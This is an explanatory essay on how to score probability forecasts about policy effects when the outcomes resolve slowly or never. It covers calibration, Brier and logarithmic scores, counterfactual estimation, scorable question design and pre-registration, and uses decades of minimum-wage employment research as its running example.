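# How to Score Probabilities About Policy Effects When the Answer Comes Slowly or Never

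## What does it mean to check a probability about a policy's effect?

A probability about a policy's effect is a number attached to a causal claim, such as "there is a 70% chance that raising the minimum wage will reduce employment". Economists, professional forecasters and now language models produce such numbers. The probability a person or model gives to a claim is called a credence. Checking a credence means comparing it with what turned out to be true, which is easy for many forecasts. A weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain can see within a day whether it rained. But employment figures alone can't show whether the minimum wage claim was true, because employment after the rise also depends on many other things.

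Language models make the problem more pressing because so many people consult them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, but 23% said they use them to learn about a current issue, which would be tens of millions of people nationwide. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks for calibrated uncertainty even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It adds that a model that talks with so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Testing whether a model's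 credences on policy questions are calibrated requires someone to supply the outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) calls a weather forecaster calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every value the forecaster uses. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if the claim about the minimum wage proves false, that alone does not discredit its 70% probability, since about three in ten such claims should prove false.

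A good calibration record is also weak evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much about the subject. Suppose that 40% of a large set of policy claims turn out true. A forecaster who knows only this base rate and answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which policies work. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that don't. Foster and Hart also recall a theorem that Foster proved with Rakesh Vohra in 1998, which shows that some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather turns out to be, and that a person who knows no meteorology can follow them.

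A forecaster can also have the opposite fault, separating true claims from false ones perfectly but giving them the wrong probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to every claim that turns out true and 25% to every claim that turns out false. Anyone with the record can correct this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Foster and Hart prove that a similar correction works as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency at which earlier claims with that same forecast came true. The difficulty for policy is that this correction needs a long record of settled questions.

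### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, which is −ln p for a true claim and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. Lower scores are better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the logarithmic score to Good in 1952.

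For a credence of 70%, the Brier score is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The logarithmic score is 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster holds and p the one the forecaster states. The expected penalty is

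q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, the same person expects 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

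The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 99% to a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6; at 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. An infinite penalty is hard to defend when the recorded answer may be wrong, as may often be the case with policy effects. The choice of rule also matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

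An average score mixes calibration with discrimination, but one can separate the two. In the version Waghmare and Ziegel describe, the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the questions themselves. With the 40% base rate from above, three forecasters might compare as follows under the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
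| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| States 70% for half the claims and 10% for the rest, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Sorts the claims the same way but states 90% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for everyone who answers these questions. The third forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores better than the first.

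Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that a split of this kind exists for every proper scoring rule. They also give people who act on forecasts a reason to care about calibration. If a decision-maker always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then the miscalibration term, computed with the penalties the decision implies, equals the decision-maker's regret, which is what they lost by trusting the stated numbers.

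### A difference between two worlds

The formula needs an outcome, y, and for rain there is one. But a policy's effect on employment is employment with the policy, which statisticians write as Y(1), minus employment without it, Y(0). For any one person or place, we can observe at most one of the two. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the statistician Paul Holland's name for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

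The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known case. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its hourly minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Records can show how many people worked in the state's fast-food restaurants afterwards, but even better records couldn't show how many would have worked there if the minimum had stayed at $4.25. Researchers have to estimate that number, called the counterfactual, from other evidence, and they can do so in several ways.

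In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who gets the programme, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The difference between their average outcomes is therefore an estimate of the programme's average effect. Many policies cannot be tested this way. For example, no one can decide by lottery which young people may attend upper-secondary school.

A natural experiment is an event that exposes some people or places to a policy, and not others, without a researcher assigning them. A change in the law on one side of a state border is an example. Because no lottery decided which side got the new law, the researcher has to argue that the two sides were otherwise comparable.

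Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated place from the change in the treated place over the same period. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger used this method to compare restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania, where it had not, and found no loss of jobs.

Synthetic control replaces the single comparison place with a weighted mix of untreated places. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mix resembles the treated place in the years before the policy. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) called synthetic control arguably the most important innovation in policy evaluation of the previous fifteen years.

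Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from two or more studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues write in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that it can improve precision and may settle controversies between conflicting studies, but warn that it can seriously mislead, for instance when the studies are biased.

Each method relies on an assumption to estimate what would have happened without the policy, and that assumption can fail. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025) explains that difference-in-differences is popular because it can account for unmeasured differences between places. However, the method requires the places to have been on parallel trends. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) examines a case where they were not. Some US states expanded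 Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and others did not. Insurance coverage in the two groups was visibly diverging before any expansion took effect.

So the y used to score a probability about a policy's effect is always somebody's estimate. This reference estimate may come from a study, a meta-analysis, or a panel's judgment, and any error in it affects the score. It also has to measure the estimand, which is the exact quantity the claim is about (which policy, whom it affects, which outcome, and over what period). The word "employment" alone doesn't specify the estimand, because it might mean jobs, hours, or the own-wage elasticity (the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the affected workers' wages).

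### Prompt, delayed, partial and no resolution

A question resolves when its answer is settled, so that a credence on it can be scored. Policy questions differ a good deal in how soon and how fully they resolve.

Resolution is prompt when the answer arrives within weeks or months and leaves little to argue about, as when the question is whether a finished trial of a tutoring scheme will report higher test scores. Resolution is delayed when the evidence will be good but slow, as with a trial that tracks participants' earnings for ten years. By then the developer may have retired the model whose probability is being checked.

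Partial resolution is common in economics. Later studies may agree that job losses from a minimum wage rise are small but disagree on whether there are any, or they may settle the question for teenagers but not for everyone else. Some questions are never resolved, such as whether a country's unemployment would be lower today if it had stayed out of a currency union twenty years ago. We can't observe what would have happened had it stayed out, and there may be no combination of other countries similar enough to serve as a comparison.

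Scoring only the questions that are answered quickly can mislead us about a model's calibration. Questions with quick, clear answers tend to concern narrow programmes that suit a trial, so a model could be well calibrated on those and badly overconfident about trade policy.

### How many settled questions a check needs

Suppose a forecaster has given a credence of 70% to each of 50 claims, the claims are independent of one another, and all 50 have resolved. If the forecaster is calibrated, the share that turn out true will be near 70%, with a standard error of

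√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. In roughly 95% of cases, then, a calibrated forecaster's share will fall between 57% and 83%. That is a wide band. A forecaster whose "70%" claims really come true only 60% of the time would land inside it about two times in three. For a four-in-five chance of catching that forecaster one would need about 170 resolved questions, and if the true rate were 65%, nearly 700. These totals are for a single level of credence; the claims at 20% or 90% need their own. Even the error bars need care at this scale: *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual ones, which rest on the central limit theorem, for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions.

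Questions about a policy's effects may not be independent. Ten questions about one minimum wage rise, such as its effects on teenagers, restaurants and hours, might all be resolved by the same comparison of payroll records across a state border. If the neighbouring state was a poor stand-in, all ten answers are wrong. Questions can also depend on the same disputed theory. The Nobel Prize background paper explains that where a few companies dominate a local labour market they can hold wages down, in which case a higher minimum wage may increase employment. A forecaster's opinion about how common such companies are will shape the answers to dozens of questions, so the score on those questions largely tests that one opinion.

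Survey statisticians correct for related questions by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related questions and ρ is the correlation within a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety tests of AI models. If the 50 questions fall into five groups of ten, a correlation of only 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 26 independent questions and raises the standard error from 6.5 points to 8.9. A correlation of 0.5 makes them equivalent to about nine and raises the standard error to 15 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that a perfectly correlated group counts as a single observation. Likewise, a model that gives the same 70% to a million users has made one forecast, so its popularity increases the harm from an error but adds no evidence.

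When there are few groups, one also can't reliably estimate the correlation from the data and adjust for it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups, below which the adjusted standard errors tend to be too small. For policy forecasts, that would mean about 50 separate disputes, each with its own data and resolution.

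## How must a policy question be worded so that later evidence can settle it?

Two careful studies can give different answers to "Do minimum wages reduce employment?" without either being wrong. The question leaves open how large the increase is, which workers count, whether employment means jobs or hours, how long after the increase to look, and whether a tiny effect is enough for a yes.

These choices can change the answer even within one study. Clemens and Strain (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes*, compared US states that raised their minimum wages in the 2010s with states that did not. They first counted a rise as large if new state laws added at least $1 to the minimum between January 2013 and January 2015. The table gives their estimates of how the share of people with jobs changed, relative to states with no rise.

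| Size of rise | Workers | Period | Change in share with jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Aged 16–25, high school not completed | Average of all planned estimates | −3.4 points |
| Small | Aged 16–25, high school not completed | Average of all planned estimates | +1.3 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Large | Everyone aged 16–21 | Average of all planned estimates | −1.9 points |
| Large | Aged 16–25, high school not completed | 2015 only | −1.5 points |
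| Large | Aged 16–25, high school not completed | 2019 only | −4.2 points |

Even "small" needs a definition, because the minimum wage rose by about 26% in the states with small rises and 38% in those with large ones. Percentage points can also mislead. In the large-rise states, only about 19% of the less-educated group had jobs to begin with, so a fall of 3.4 points means the group lost about 18% of its jobs.

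### From "any effect" to a threshold

The own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in jobs divided by the percentage change in average hourly pay, helps to separate a trivial effect from one that matters. If a minimum wage rise lifts fast-food workers' average hourly pay by 10% and reduces the number of jobs by 2%, the elasticity is −2/10, or −0.2. If hours per job stay the same, the workers' total earnings grow by about 8% instead of 10%, so the job losses cancel about a fifth of the possible gain.

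If wages change by w per cent and the elasticity is e, total earnings change by roughly w(1 + e) per cent. At an elasticity of −0.5, job losses cancel half the gain, and at −1 the workers as a group gain nothing. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) report a median of −0.13 across 72 studies in academic journals, which they take to mean that job losses offset only about 13 per cent of the potential earnings gains.

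One can replace the original question with a threshold claim, such as "the own-wage elasticity is below −0.5", meaning that job losses cancel more than half of the wage gain. A forecaster might reasonably give 70% to "below zero" and 15% to "below −0.5". Together, these probabilities are much more informative than the first alone. The threshold at zero is the hardest to resolve if the true effect is small, because a study would have to distinguish an elasticity of −0.05 from zero.

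The question has to name the elasticity, because economists use one that divides by the percentage change in the group's average wage and another that divides by the percentage change in the minimum wage. For large increases and the less-educated group, Clemens and Strain estimate −1.02 on the first measure and −0.48 on the second. Both estimates come from the same data, and they differ because the minimum wage rose by 38% while the group's average wage rose by only 18%.

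The question also has to concern a minimum-wage rise that changed wages appreciably, because otherwise calculating the elasticity means dividing by a number close to zero. For states that raise their minimum wage each year in line with inflation, Clemens and Strain's 95% interval for the less-educated group runs from −5.16 to 4.32, which is too wide to show whether the elasticity is above or below any threshold worth asking about.

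### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

Forecasting questions often take the form "if the government adopts this policy, what will happen?" An answer to such a question is usually not an estimate of the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mandates may reduce deaths, but high deaths also make mandates more likely. A forecaster convinced that mandates save lives may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

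Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Say that a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely. A severe one kills 600,000 people without a mandate and 500,000 with it; a mild one kills 200,000 without and 150,000 with. The mandate saves lives either way. But suppose the government would impose it in 80% of severe pandemics and only 20% of mild ones. Then

expected deaths given a mandate = 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 150,000 = 430,000,

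expected deaths given no mandate = 0.2 × 600,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 280,000.

Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other suggests that the mandate causes 150,000 deaths, when on average it prevents 75,000.

Forecasts about minimum wages have a similar problem, but in the opposite direction. In Clemens and Strain's data, income per head grew by about $7,500 more in states with large minimum-wage rises than in states with none, and employment among people aged 26 to 54 also grew faster. A forecast of youth employment "if the state passes a large rise" would therefore partly reflect the stronger economies of states that pass such rises, as well as any effect of the rise itself.

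Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to predict the outcome if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else equal in the short run, and the outcome without it. The word "immediately" matters because forecasters asked about a mandate starting a year from now would also have to guess how the pandemic would change before then. This wording defines the right quantity, but nobody will observe both outcomes, so the researchers score forecasters against one another.

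Randomizing the decision would fix the conditional question. If a coin toss decided whether to impose the mandate, severe pandemics would be equally common with and without it. Expected deaths would be 325,000 with the mandate and 400,000 without it, and the difference would be the mandate's true effect. A single toss would still show only one of the two outcomes, so measuring the effect would take many tosses, for instance one for each state.

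Randomization also solves a problem with incentives. In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each of several options, and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose. Forecasts about the rejected options are never scored. Someone who wants option A can therefore exaggerate the harm of option B without losing money, provided the decision-maker believes the forecast and picks A. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that the standard solution gives every option some chance of selection, even those the market expects to do worse. The chance can be tiny, but then the payments must be very large when such an option is selected. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, add that decision markets may still fail to reveal causal beliefs.

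Governments rarely choose policies by lottery, because a minister would sometimes have to adopt the policy with the worse forecast and explain to the people it harmed that it was chosen at random. For most policies, the question therefore has to be about the effect itself and specify which estimate of the effect will count.

### The clauses of a scorable question

A question that later evidence can settle needs at least six clauses. Here is how they might look for the minimum wage.

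| Clause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Estimand | The own-wage elasticity of jobs, for people aged 16–25 who have not completed high school, four years after a US state begins a rise of at least $1 within two years, is below −0.5 |
| Reference estimate | The median of the qualifying studies in Dube and Zipperer's online repository |
| Estimator | Difference-in-differences, comparing states that made such a rise with states that made none |
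| Date | The last version of the repository released before the end of 2031 |
| Conflicting studies | The median decides, with one estimate per study, chosen by the study's authors as their main one |
| Voiding | No score if fewer than three studies qualify, or if Congress raises the federal minimum during the four years |

The question should specify the source and version of the reference estimate, because the source can change. Dube and Zipperer's repository of minimum wage studies began with 88 studies, and version 2025.9.1 has 97, of which 78 are in peer-reviewed journals. The repository's entry rules also affect the answer. It includes a study only if the study finds a statistically significant rise in wages for the same workers, which keeps out elasticities with a denominator near zero.

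The question should specify the estimator because economists disagree about which one to trust. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, take issue with two prominent publications that recommend "clean" event studies and report that these show little or no job loss. Such studies track employment before and after each separate minimum-wage rise and compare it with employment in places that had none. If the question leaves the estimator open, whoever resolves it can choose a side in that dispute after seeing the results.

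The question must fix both the last year of data and the day of resolution. In *Minimum Wage Analysis Using a Pre-Committed Research Design*, Clemens and Strain (2019) estimated the employment loss from large minimum wage increases at just over 2 percentage points, using data through 2017. The estimate was roughly 2.5 points in the 2020 edition, which added another year of data, and the final average, with data through 2019, was 2.65. A claim that the loss exceeds 2.5 points would therefore have been false with data through 2017 but true with data through 2019.

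Even a single study can produce conflicting results. Clemens and Strain used two government surveys to compare states that raised the minimum wage slightly with states that didn't raise it. In one survey, employment in the less-educated group grew a little less in the states with small rises, and in the other it grew noticeably more. They attribute the difference to sampling and average the two results, which is reasonable, but someone who preferred either answer could have found a reason to use only the survey that supported it.

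A voiding clause cancels a question if an event makes the planned comparison meaningless. Several states in Clemens and Strain's sample passed new minimum wage laws halfway through, which moved them from one group to another. Dropping these states barely changed the result for 2019. Regrouping the states by their later laws moved the estimate for the less-educated group from −4.2 points to −3.1, and the 95% interval then included zero. The pandemic was a bigger shock, and Clemens and Strain doubt that a plan could easily have allowed for it. The clause should name events, such as a new federal law, rather than results, or people will use it to void the questions they got wrong.

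### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

Researchers can make the same kind of commitment about their own work with a pre-analysis plan, a dated document that sets out the data, comparisons and calculations before they have the results. These plans are common for experiments but rare for studies of laws, where researchers can't control when the policy changes or what else happens at the time.

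The economist David Neumark made an early attempt to set a study's design before the data came out, using the federal minimum wage rises of October 1996 and September 1997, as Neumark and Yen (2021) describe in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*. He sent the design to the journal *Industrial Relations* before the government released the first relevant survey data at the end of May 1997. The journal committed to judging the paper on its design, so that editors and referees could not favour a result they liked. It had invited other researchers to do the same, but none took part. Neumark's paper, published in 2001, found delayed job losses among some workers aged 16 to 24 and among the less educated, but not among teenagers. Some of the results were fragile, perhaps because the plan ruled out using data on earlier rises.

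Neumark and Yen repeated the exercise for city minimum wages, registering their plan and computer code on 24 September 2019, two days before the first summary data for 2018 came out. Nationally, they found some evidence of job losses among teenagers but not among young adults or high school dropouts, almost the reverse of the 2001 pattern. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different minimum wage increases in different decades. But even though both had fixed their methods in advance, the same forecast about teenagers would have scored badly against one and well against the other.

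In a larger project, Clemens and Strain committed in January 2017 to running specified models on each new year of data through 2019. They had already analysed data through 2015. The models compare 2011–2013 with the years after 2014 in four groups of states: those with large, small, inflation-linked and no minimum-wage rises. Some models also subtract the change among people aged 26 to 54 in the same state, to remove the effect of a local boom. Clemens and Strain use averages over all the planned models as their headline figures, so they cannot promote the most striking one. For the less-educated group after large rises, the average is −3.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.7 to −0.5.

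The plan allowed some adjustments, such as an extra control for state income, so Clemens and Strain also report the original models' estimate without any adjustments, which is −3.2. They then tried a newer estimator that was not in the plan and got about −3, so the choice of estimator made little difference here.

They had also committed to studying hours. The final version of Clemens and Strain (2025), *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes on Hours*, appeared in *Economics Letters* in February 2026. They estimate that large minimum wage rises cut the less-educated group's usual working week by 0.94 hours on average, and they find no detectable effect from small rises. The hours result is weaker as a second confirmation than it looks, because people without jobs count as working zero hours. If the average lost job was 25 hours a week, the 3.4-point fall in employment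 alone would account for 0.85 of the 0.94 hours.

Whether employment is measured in jobs or hours could still change the answer to a question. The own-wage elasticity is −1.02 for jobs and −0.76 for hours. With wages up by 18%, the jobs figure implies that the group's total earnings fell by about 4%, while the hours figure implies that they rose by about 2%. The uncertainty around both figures is far wider than the gap between them, but a question about total earnings would need to specify whether to use jobs or hours.

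Pre-commitment prevents researchers from trying many models and reporting the one they like, and from picking a convenient subgroup after seeing the results. The second protection matters a lot here because the main finding is the difference between large and small minimum wage increases. Pre-commitment protects less well when researchers have already seen part of the data. Clemens and Strain knew the results through 2015 when they wrote their plan, and by their estimates employment in the less-educated group had already fallen by 1.5 points, so the later growth of the effect is the better test. To address this problem, Neumark and Yen also reported estimates that rely only on the minimum wage changes whose effects they had not yet seen.

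A plan can't make the comparison valid either. If youth employment in California and New York would have diverged from the rest of the country even without a minimum wage rise, the planned models will include that divergence in the estimated effect. Clemens and Strain argue that the stronger economies of the large-rise states would, if anything, hide job losses, which is plausible but not proven. They also concede that they generally can't separate the effect of a rise's size from the effect of time passing, because states phased in the large rises over several years. And a plan binds only the people who wrote it, so other economists can reject the answer if they think the design is wrong.

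## What has three decades of minimum wage research settled?

Few policy questions have attracted as many economists or as much data as the effect of minimum wages on jobs. If later evidence can settle a credence about any disputed policy, it should be able to settle one about this. In 1982 Charles Brown, Curtis Gilroy and Andrew Kohen reviewed the existing research and concluded that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment by 1% to 3%. Most of that research followed national employment over time, so it couldn't compare places that had an increase with places that didn't. By the early 1990s enough states had set minimums above the federal one for economists to compare states with each other.

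### New Jersey, measured three times

Card and Krueger's 1994 comparison of New Jersey with eastern Pennsylvania is the best known of the new studies. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants shortly before New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19% and again about eight months later, counting two part-time workers as one full-time worker. The average restaurant went from 20.4 workers to 21.0 in New Jersey and from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. Relative to Pennsylvania, New Jersey gained about 2.8 workers per restaurant, or 13% of its starting level.

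Nearly four-fifths of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. The result therefore depends on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would have had a similar fall without the minimum wage increase. The 95% interval was also wide, from almost no gain to a gain of more than five workers.

In 2000 David Neumark and William Wascher repeated the comparison with payroll records from restaurants in the same chains and found that employment in New Jersey fell by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government records from employers' unemployment insurance filings, which cover nearly every restaurant. They found changes too small to distinguish from zero and traced much of Neumark and Wascher's result to the restaurants of a single Burger King franchisee in Pennsylvania.

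I trust the government records most, because nobody chose which restaurants went into them, but they can't exclude job losses of a per cent or two. Even with perfect records, a comparison of two states can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of anything else that happened in only one of them that year.

### Neighbouring counties

Using many borders instead of one reduces that problem. In *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders* (2010), Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared restaurant jobs from 1990 to 2006 in about 300 pairs of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state line. This comparison implied that a higher minimum wage caused no job loss, whereas a conventional comparison of all counties implied that a 10% rise cuts restaurant jobs by about 1.8%. They argue that states with high minimums cluster in regions where low-wage employment was growing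 slowly anyway, so a national comparison mistakes a regional trend for an effect of the minimum wage.

Two counties that share a border may still have few economic ties. *What's Across the Border* (Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2022) instead compared places within commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, using only zones that straddle a state line. This comparison again showed job losses. Defenders of the border-county result reply that the losses come from the 1990s, when state minimum wage rises were few and small and the places being compared were already following different economic trends. They find no job losses when they run the commuting-zone comparison on data from after 2000.

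Both sides in this exchange agree that researchers should compare nearby places, but they disagree about what counts as nearby and which decade's data to trust.

### Counting jobs around the new minimum

The studies so far look at one industry. Looking at all jobs in a state instead is hard, because a minimum wage rise touches only a few per cent of them and ordinary swings in the rest can drown the effect. Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer found a way round this in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). Their method, the bunching estimator, uses the fact that a minimum wage rise should change the number of jobs near the new minimum and leave the number of well-paid jobs alone. They applied it to 138 state rises between 1979 and 2016, which averaged about 10%. It works like this:

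1. Sort a state's jobs by hourly wage into one-dollar bands, measured from the new minimum. A household survey supplies the share of jobs in each band and payroll records supply the total.
2. For each band, compare the change in jobs after the rise with the change in states that did not raise their minimum.
3. Add up the changes in the four bands below the new minimum. These are the "missing" jobs. Employers have either raised their pay or cut them.
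4. Add up the changes in the five bands that start at the new minimum. These are the "excess" jobs, most of them old jobs with a pay rise.
5. Add the two totals. If every missing job has reappeared as an excess job, the sum is zero. If employers cut some of them, it is negative.

In the version of the method that later researchers have mostly adopted, for every 10,000 jobs in the state, about 169 paying less than the new minimum disappeared and about 166 paying just above it appeared, a net loss of two or three jobs.

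When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reproduce this result, they report a standard error that implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 45 jobs per 10,000 to a gain of about 40. A loss of 45 would be about a quarter of the jobs that went missing. The original study is therefore strong evidence against employers cutting most of the jobs a higher minimum affects, but much weaker evidence against their cutting one in ten.

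The method also provides a check on the comparison it uses. Dube and Lindner think a minimum wage is unlikely to do much to jobs paying far above it, so they would suspect the comparison if those jobs appeared to vanish after a rise. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez disagree, and much of the current dispute is about this.

### Four summaries of much the same literature

Researchers have published hundreds of conflicting estimates of the minimum wage's effects. Reviews of this literature also disagree, although they overlap heavily in the studies they cover.

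Hristos Doucouliagos and Tom Stanley collected 1,474 estimates from 64 US studies in *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum-Wage Research?* (2009). The simple average was an elasticity of about −0.19, meaning that a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts jobs by 1.9%. But they suspected that journals had preferred studies that found job losses. In that case, a small, noisy study would be published only if it happened to find a big loss, so they looked to the larger, more precise studies for estimates closer to the truth. Those estimates clustered near zero, and when they corrected for this pattern, the average effect almost disappeared. The correction assumes that precise studies are no more biased than noisy ones, but a very large sample can make an estimate precise even when a bad comparison group makes it wrong.

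Neumark and Peter Shirley, in *Myth or Measurement* (2022), collected each study's preferred estimates of employment effects, asking the researchers where necessary, and counted how many were negative. About 79% were, compared with the roughly half one would expect if minimum wages had no effect and journals favored neither sign. The pattern was stronger for teenagers and the less educated and weaker in studies of low-wage industries.

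The median own-wage elasticity of −0.13 in Dube and Zipperer's review is compatible with Neumark and Shirley's count, because a median below zero means that most estimates are negative. The count treats an elasticity of −0.02 the same as one of −2, so it shows the direction of most estimates but not their size. Dube and Zipperer measure the size, and they also report that estimates published since 2010 tend to be closer to zero.

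In their chapter *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (2024), Dube and Lindner put most weight on event studies with clean comparison states, rather than tallying results across all studies. They argue that older regressions, which pool all states and years, can mislead, for instance by using a state that has recently raised its own minimum as the comparison for another. One of the event studies is their own estimate for restaurants, based on 60 state increases, which gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.03 with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.3.

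Some of the disagreement is only about units. In one of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's estimates for restaurants, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raises average pay by 1.6% and cuts jobs by 1.1%. The elasticity of employment is −0.11 with respect to the minimum wage, which sounds trivial, but −0.68 with respect to average pay, which means that job losses cancel about two-thirds of the gain from higher pay. A reviewer can make the same effect look small or large by choosing which elasticity to report.

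The remaining disagreement is about which estimates to believe. Doucouliagos and Stanley trust the most precise estimates, Dube and Lindner trust those from a particular study design, and Neumark and Shirley trust each study's preferred estimate. Neumark (2022), in slides for a talk titled *What Can We Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment*, called the United States an ideal setting for studying the question and then added, "we still haven't answered the question".

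### The newer designs, with job losses

Until 2026, the disagreement seemed to depend on method, with older regressions finding job losses and newer event studies finding none. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez challenge that pattern with an event study that uses the same 138 minimum wage increases as Cengiz and his co-authors but changes some other choices in the analysis. The table gives their estimates of the average change in jobs over the five years starting when the minimum wage rises.

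| How they measure jobs | All jobs, large states count more | All jobs, states count equally | Restaurants, large states count more | Restaurants, states count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per resident, as in the 2019 study | −0.1% | +0.1% | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| With each state's population held fixed | −0.6% | −1.3% | −1.4% | −1.6% |
| Same, without rises that closely follow another | −0.9% | −1.5% | −1.8% | −2.2% |

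Only the two estimates for all jobs in the top row are indistinguishable from zero.

An example helps explain the move from the first row to the second. Suppose a state has 1,000 residents and 600 jobs, and after a minimum wage increase it loses 10 residents and 6 jobs. Jobs per resident stay at 0.6, so a study that divides by current population finds no effect, even though 6 jobs are gone. If the residents left because work had become harder to find, dividing by population hides part of the harm. If they left because of rents, dividing by population is correct, and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez have attributed job losses to the minimum wage that were caused by the housing market.

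They find that population falls by 0.8% to 1% after a rise when all states are weighted equally, but they detect no fall when larger states get more weight. I doubt that a 10% rise in the minimum drives away nearly one resident in a hundred, when fewer than two jobs in a hundred paid less than the new minimum and were affected by it. Some other difference between the states seems a more likely explanation. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to the paper, raises the same question about housing costs.

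A similar puzzle concerns which jobs disappear. When population is held fixed and states count equally, employment falls by 1.3%, and nearly two-thirds of that loss is in jobs paying at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Dube and Lindner think this shows that the comparison has failed. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reply that a higher minimum can close a business, putting the manager out of work along with the cashier. Other studies do find that minimum wages cause some firms to close. But to explain these figures, closures would have to eliminate more than twice as many well-paid jobs as the increase eliminates near the minimum, which seems unlikely.

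The restaurant results are harder to dismiss. Restaurants employ many of the workers the minimum wage affects, and the estimates for restaurants are negative in every version, including the one that divides by current population.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez also rework Dube and Lindner's elasticity of −0.03, which gives more weight to states with more people. If each state counts equally, the elasticity becomes −0.38. California and New York account for most of the difference. When those two states are excluded, the elasticity is −0.43 with population weights and −0.51 with equal weights. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest that a state minimum matters less in big cities, where pay is already higher. If so, −0.03 could be right for the average worker and −0.38 for the average state, and the definition of the estimand has to specify which is meant.

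Dube and Lindner stop following a state when the next federal rise arrives, so only 18 of the 60 rises they study have the full six years of data. Their average therefore gives more weight to the first year or so, before employers have had time to close restaurants or buy machines.

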